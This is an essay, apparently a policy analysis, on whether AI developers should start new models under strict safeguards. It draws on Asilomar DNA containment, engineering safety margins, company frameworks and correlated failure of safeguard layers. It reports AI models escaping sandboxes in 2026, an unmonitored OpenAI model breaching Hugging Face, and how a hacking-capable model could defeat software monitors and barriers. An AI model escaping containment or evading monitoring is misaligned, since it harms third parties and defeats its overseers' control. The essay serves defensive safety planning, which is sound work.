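Some of the barriers were physical, such as air locks and laboratories with lower air pressure than the rooms around them, so that air flows in rather than out. Others were biological. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so any that escaped should die whatever gene they carried. Berg and colleagues admitted they didn't know whether added DNA might help the bacteria survive, and they wanted researchers to test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

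The scientists defined four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk, using the crude knowledge they already had. For example, DNA from mammals and birds was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers therefore had to use weakened bacteria and a laboratory at the second-highest level until they had fully characterized a piece of such DNA. They were to postpone a few experiments altogether, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

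The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. Its draft, the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set containment high at the start, allowed changes only when evidence supported a different assessment of the risk, and required a review at least once a year. For one class of weakened bacteria, the added DNA had to survive in fewer than 1 in 100 million cells under natural conditions. If a worker accidentally swallowed 1,000 of these bacteria, the chance that even one would survive was below 1 in 100,000. But 10 liters of dense culture, with about a billion bacteria per milliliter, could leave up to 100,000 survivors. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar wanted to postpone experiments with harmful products in volumes above 10 liters. Researchers know the volume before they start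 an experiment, much as AI developers know the training compute before they train a model.

The NIH's advisers disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that the benefit of the doubt should go to those who were worried, because scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wanted the NIH to study the most hazardous experiments in its most secure laboratories and adjust the rules based on the results.

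The NIH adopted its guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978. Katja Grace later concluded, in a study published by MIRI, that the specific dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace also found that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general.

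The case shows that people can choose strict settings without a detailed forecast and loosen them later. It is weaker evidence that starting strict prevents disasters, since there was apparently no disaster to prevent.

AI also differs from recombinant DNA in ways that make relaxing the rules harder. AI models can look for flaws in their containment, which bacteria can't do, and models broke out of a sandbox in 2026. Biologists could use what they learned about a weakened strain in the next experiment, but a sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one. The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules, whereas the leading AI developers are rival companies with their own funds.

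### How engineers allow for what they don't know

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Roulette players face risk, because they know the probability of each outcome. Under uncertainty, people don't know the probabilities and may not know all the possible outcomes. Engineers have to deal with both, since nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unexpected failure in complex new software.

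Several common engineering practices protect against both kinds of danger. One is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. A builder who uses fireproof material doesn't have to keep flammable material cool. Similarly, an AI developer can leave papers on nerve agents out of the training data instead of teaching the model to refuse questions about them.

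Engineers also leave a margin. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the heaviest load its designers expect. The margin covers unusually heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can partly estimate. It is also meant to cover mistakes in the theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

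A regulator who thought that models became dangerous at around 10^26 FLOP could cap training at 10^25, a safety factor of 10. But engineers usually choose a safety factor for a particular way of failing, and a smaller training run doesn't make it safe to give a model the password to a bank account. Engineers have also used safety factors since the nineteenth century and have seen many structures stand or fall, while regulators have no such record for AI. And in about two years, better training methods could let a 10^25 FLOP run produce a model as capable as a 10^26 FLOP run does today.

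A third practice is to build several independent barriers. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and four could flood without danger. Its owners thought it unsinkable and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a new ship whose designers calculate that it will almost certainly not sink, so lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation could be wrong and the result would be disastrous.

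This argument has no obvious stopping point, because the same doubt would justify a second set of lifeboats. Hansson leaves it to engineers to judge where to stop, and they have to consider cost. An extra barrier can also make people less careful. For example, drivers with better brakes tend to drive faster or brake later. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards for its July 2026 hacking tests to measure their full abilities, so it depended more on the sandbox.

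Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 such principles and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. "Safe fail" covers designs that remain safe when something fails. For example, a train with a dead man's handle stops if the driver falls asleep and lets go. An AI developer could build its computing cluster so that a model stops running if its monitoring stops.

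### Strict-first and loose-first rules

A strict-first rule starts every new model under strict safeguards and relaxes them as evidence of safety comes in. A loose-first rule starts with ordinary safeguards and tightens them when someone finds a dangerous capability. The choice matters most before any test results exist or when the results are wrong.

OpenAI's July incident shows how starting with loose safeguards can fail. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system checks the model's internal calculations at every token and aims to raise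 an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the compute needed.

A simple calculation can help a developer decide where to start. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous enough to need the strict settings. Let q be the chance that such a model causes serious harm before anyone tightens loose settings, L the cost of that harm, and S the cost of keeping strict settings until the tests are finished. If the strict settings would prevent the harm, they are worth their cost when

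p × q × L > S, or p > S / (q × L)

Suppose strict settings cost $50 million, the harm would cost $10 billion, and q is 10 percent. Strict settings are then worthwhile if p is above 5 percent. The developer only has to judge whether p is more than 1 in 20, without estimating it closely or predicting which dangerous skill the model will have. The developer still needs a rough idea of how bad the harm could be, because the threshold falls to 0.05 percent if the harm could reach $1 trillion. The threshold doubles if strict settings prevent only half of the harm.

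Safeguards that are too strict are also easier to correct than safeguards that are too loose. A developer who was too strict loses time and money before relaxing the settings, while one who was too loose may have the model's weights stolen and never get them back. But people notice a theft more easily than a medicine that reached patients a year late because a useful model was restricted.

Strict settings can also prevent the developer from gathering the evidence needed to relax them. A developer can't learn how a model would behave on the internet if the model has no internet access. The developer can reduce this problem by loosening one restriction at a time for a small group while keeping the others in place, much as Handler wanted to study dangerous DNA inside the most secure laboratories. It can also set a date to review each restriction, so that a temporary precaution does not become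 permanent through neglect.

### What the law requires

European law contains elements of both rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to secure a general-purpose model begins at a training compute threshold, so a developer can work out before training whether it will apply. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for adequate security throughout a model's life, but exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

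Most of the Code's other precautions depend on how capable the model is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a measure that requires companies to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. This gives a company time to plan before the model reaches the next tier, but only for the kinds of danger the company has identified.

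California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights, but the law lets the company decide how strong that protection should be.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both sets of rules, lists the main security measures for its unreleased models. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access, screens its staff, and restricts outgoing connections from sandboxes by default. These measures apply even if no test has found a dangerous skill.

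### What the companies promise

METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025. Eleven of the policies included measures to secure model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. The policies generally call for stronger security and stricter limits on use as a model approaches a threshold, so they are mostly loose-first. Many companies take some precautions from the start but reserve the strictest ones for models that have tested as dangerous.

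OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs enough safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer suited the models the company was building.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as safe enough to develop and deploy if it is below all of the framework's capability levels. The company may wait until a model reaches a level to decide on specific precautions, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. But it also sets an earlier "alert threshold" so that it can respond before a model reaches the most serious levels, and in April it added a lower tier for some dangers. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some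 safeguards before a model reaches any threshold, as part of ordinary development.

An alert threshold is a kind of safety margin, and it works only if models improve between tests by no more than that margin. A margin based on the usual pace of progress might have been too small for the jump in hacking skill from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry's security be roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3, to more kinds of misuse. The policy no longer sets out detailed future safety levels because, Anthropic explains, it can't yet specify which tests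 will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what precautions will then be enough.

Another approach is to require developers to make the case for safety before they go ahead. OpenAI wants companies to work toward "safety cases" for training, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Callahan wanted. OpenAI concedes that equally rigorous cases will be difficult to make for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that people did not plan for.

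### When nobody can rule out the danger

Companies have sometimes treated a model as dangerous before they had proof. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established this. The protections included two-person approval for access to the model's weights and limits on the data leaving Anthropic's secure systems. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 as a minimum for models that reach this weapons-related capability threshold.

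OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when its tests couldn't rule this out. The company regards a model's test results as the minimum it can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that OpenAI was going further and assuming that new models could pose a high risk.

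In August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Constantin, it paused work on the model, and from August 7 it applied the new monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On September 1 OpenAI announced that it had concluded from further tests that Astra met the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have spent more than three weeks with weaker monitoring.

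With this approach, doubt is enough to trigger a safeguard, which protects against tests that miss a skill. But it covers only the dangers a company has thought to test for. A strict default for all new models would cover the others too.

### Harmless models and careless rivals

The main objection to a strict default is that most of the models it restricts may be harmless. If 1 model in 20 is dangerous, the developer restricts the other 19 without any benefit. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 percent overhead, so a training run that would have taken 100 days takes about 120 on the same chips.

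A developer can reduce this burden by applying the strict default only to models trained with a large amount of compute. It can also be strictest about precautions that have few drawbacks or are hard to add later. A secure building, for example, takes years to plan but doesn't make the model less useful. Long delays to a public release are harder to justify without evidence about the model, because they affect every customer.

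The other objection is that a strict developer may fall behind a careless one. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the industry. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

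The strength of this objection depends on the harm. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model, one company's restrictions may achieve little. But a better sandbox at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's models in July, whatever other developers were doing. Securing the weights even helps a company stay ahead, because competitors can't catch up by stealing them. Competition therefore gives a company little reason to weaken its containment or security, beyond saving time and money.

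Shared rules could deal with much of the remaining problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to limit how far future models can exceed human abilities and to adjust the limits as confidence in safety grows. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. This strict-first rule would apply to the whole industry, so a company that obeyed it would not fall behind others that also did. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass the first check. A company that did not join the agreement would still gain an advantage, so governments would probably have to enforce it.

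### When several safeguards fail together

A developer who can't tell how strong a safeguard needs to be can combine several. Suppose three layers stand between a model and a certain harm, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. But suppose that something defeats all three at once 5 percent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so when the common cause is absent, each fails with a probability of about 5.3 percent. The chance that all three fail is then

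0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent, which is 50 times higher than with independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would defeat it too. If the common cause couldn't reach one of the original three layers, however, the chance that all of them fail would fall to about 0.5 percent. A developer therefore gains much more from one layer that works differently than from several more of the same kind.

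The calculation applies only to layers that guard against the same harm. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal deployment and protection against misuse after release. Filters on customers' requests can't stop a model from escaping during research, so they don't count as a layer against that harm.

| Common cause | What it can weaken at once | What may still work |
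|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Sandboxes, request filters, monitoring, staged release | Filtered training data, a cap on training compute |
| A model skilled at hacking | Sandboxes, network filters, monitoring software | Physical separation, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| A rushed schedule | Security checks, tests of the data filter, waiting periods | Buildings and hardware that are already in place |
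| One management that can waive every rule | All of the company's voluntary safeguards | Legal duties, limits that other organizations enforce |

Filtering is worth combining with security because it still works after a theft. RAND's rule is that SL5 needs eight independent layers. Eight software barriers would not serve the purpose of that rule, even if different teams wrote them, because a model skilled at hacking could defeat several of them.

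A capability rating that is too low can also weaken several safeguards at once, if a company uses it to decide how strong the sandbox should be, how closely to monitor the model and how many employees may use it. A loose-first rule is especially vulnerable to this error, whereas under a strict default a low rating does no harm until somebody relies on it to relax the settings. The company can limit the damage by relaxing them one at a time and basing each decision on different evidence.

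A tight deadline can have a similar effect. Suppose a company has promised investors a new model by the end of the quarter. The engineers checking the sandbox, the team testing the data filter and the managers reviewing the release all have less time, and each group may assume that another's safeguard will make up for its own shortcuts. Work finished before training is less exposed to this pressure, which is another reason to install safeguards early.

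Finally, the same executives can often waive every safeguard a company has. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its advice, overseen by a board committee. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are not hard commitments. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews can expose a bad decision but can't stop one alone.

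A company can protect some safeguards from its own executives by giving control of them to others. A bank can enforce the spending limit, and a cloud provider can require its own approval before it raises the cap on outgoing data. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so executives can't legally ignore a rule while it remains in force. They can still rewrite the framework, though OpenAI promises in its own to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
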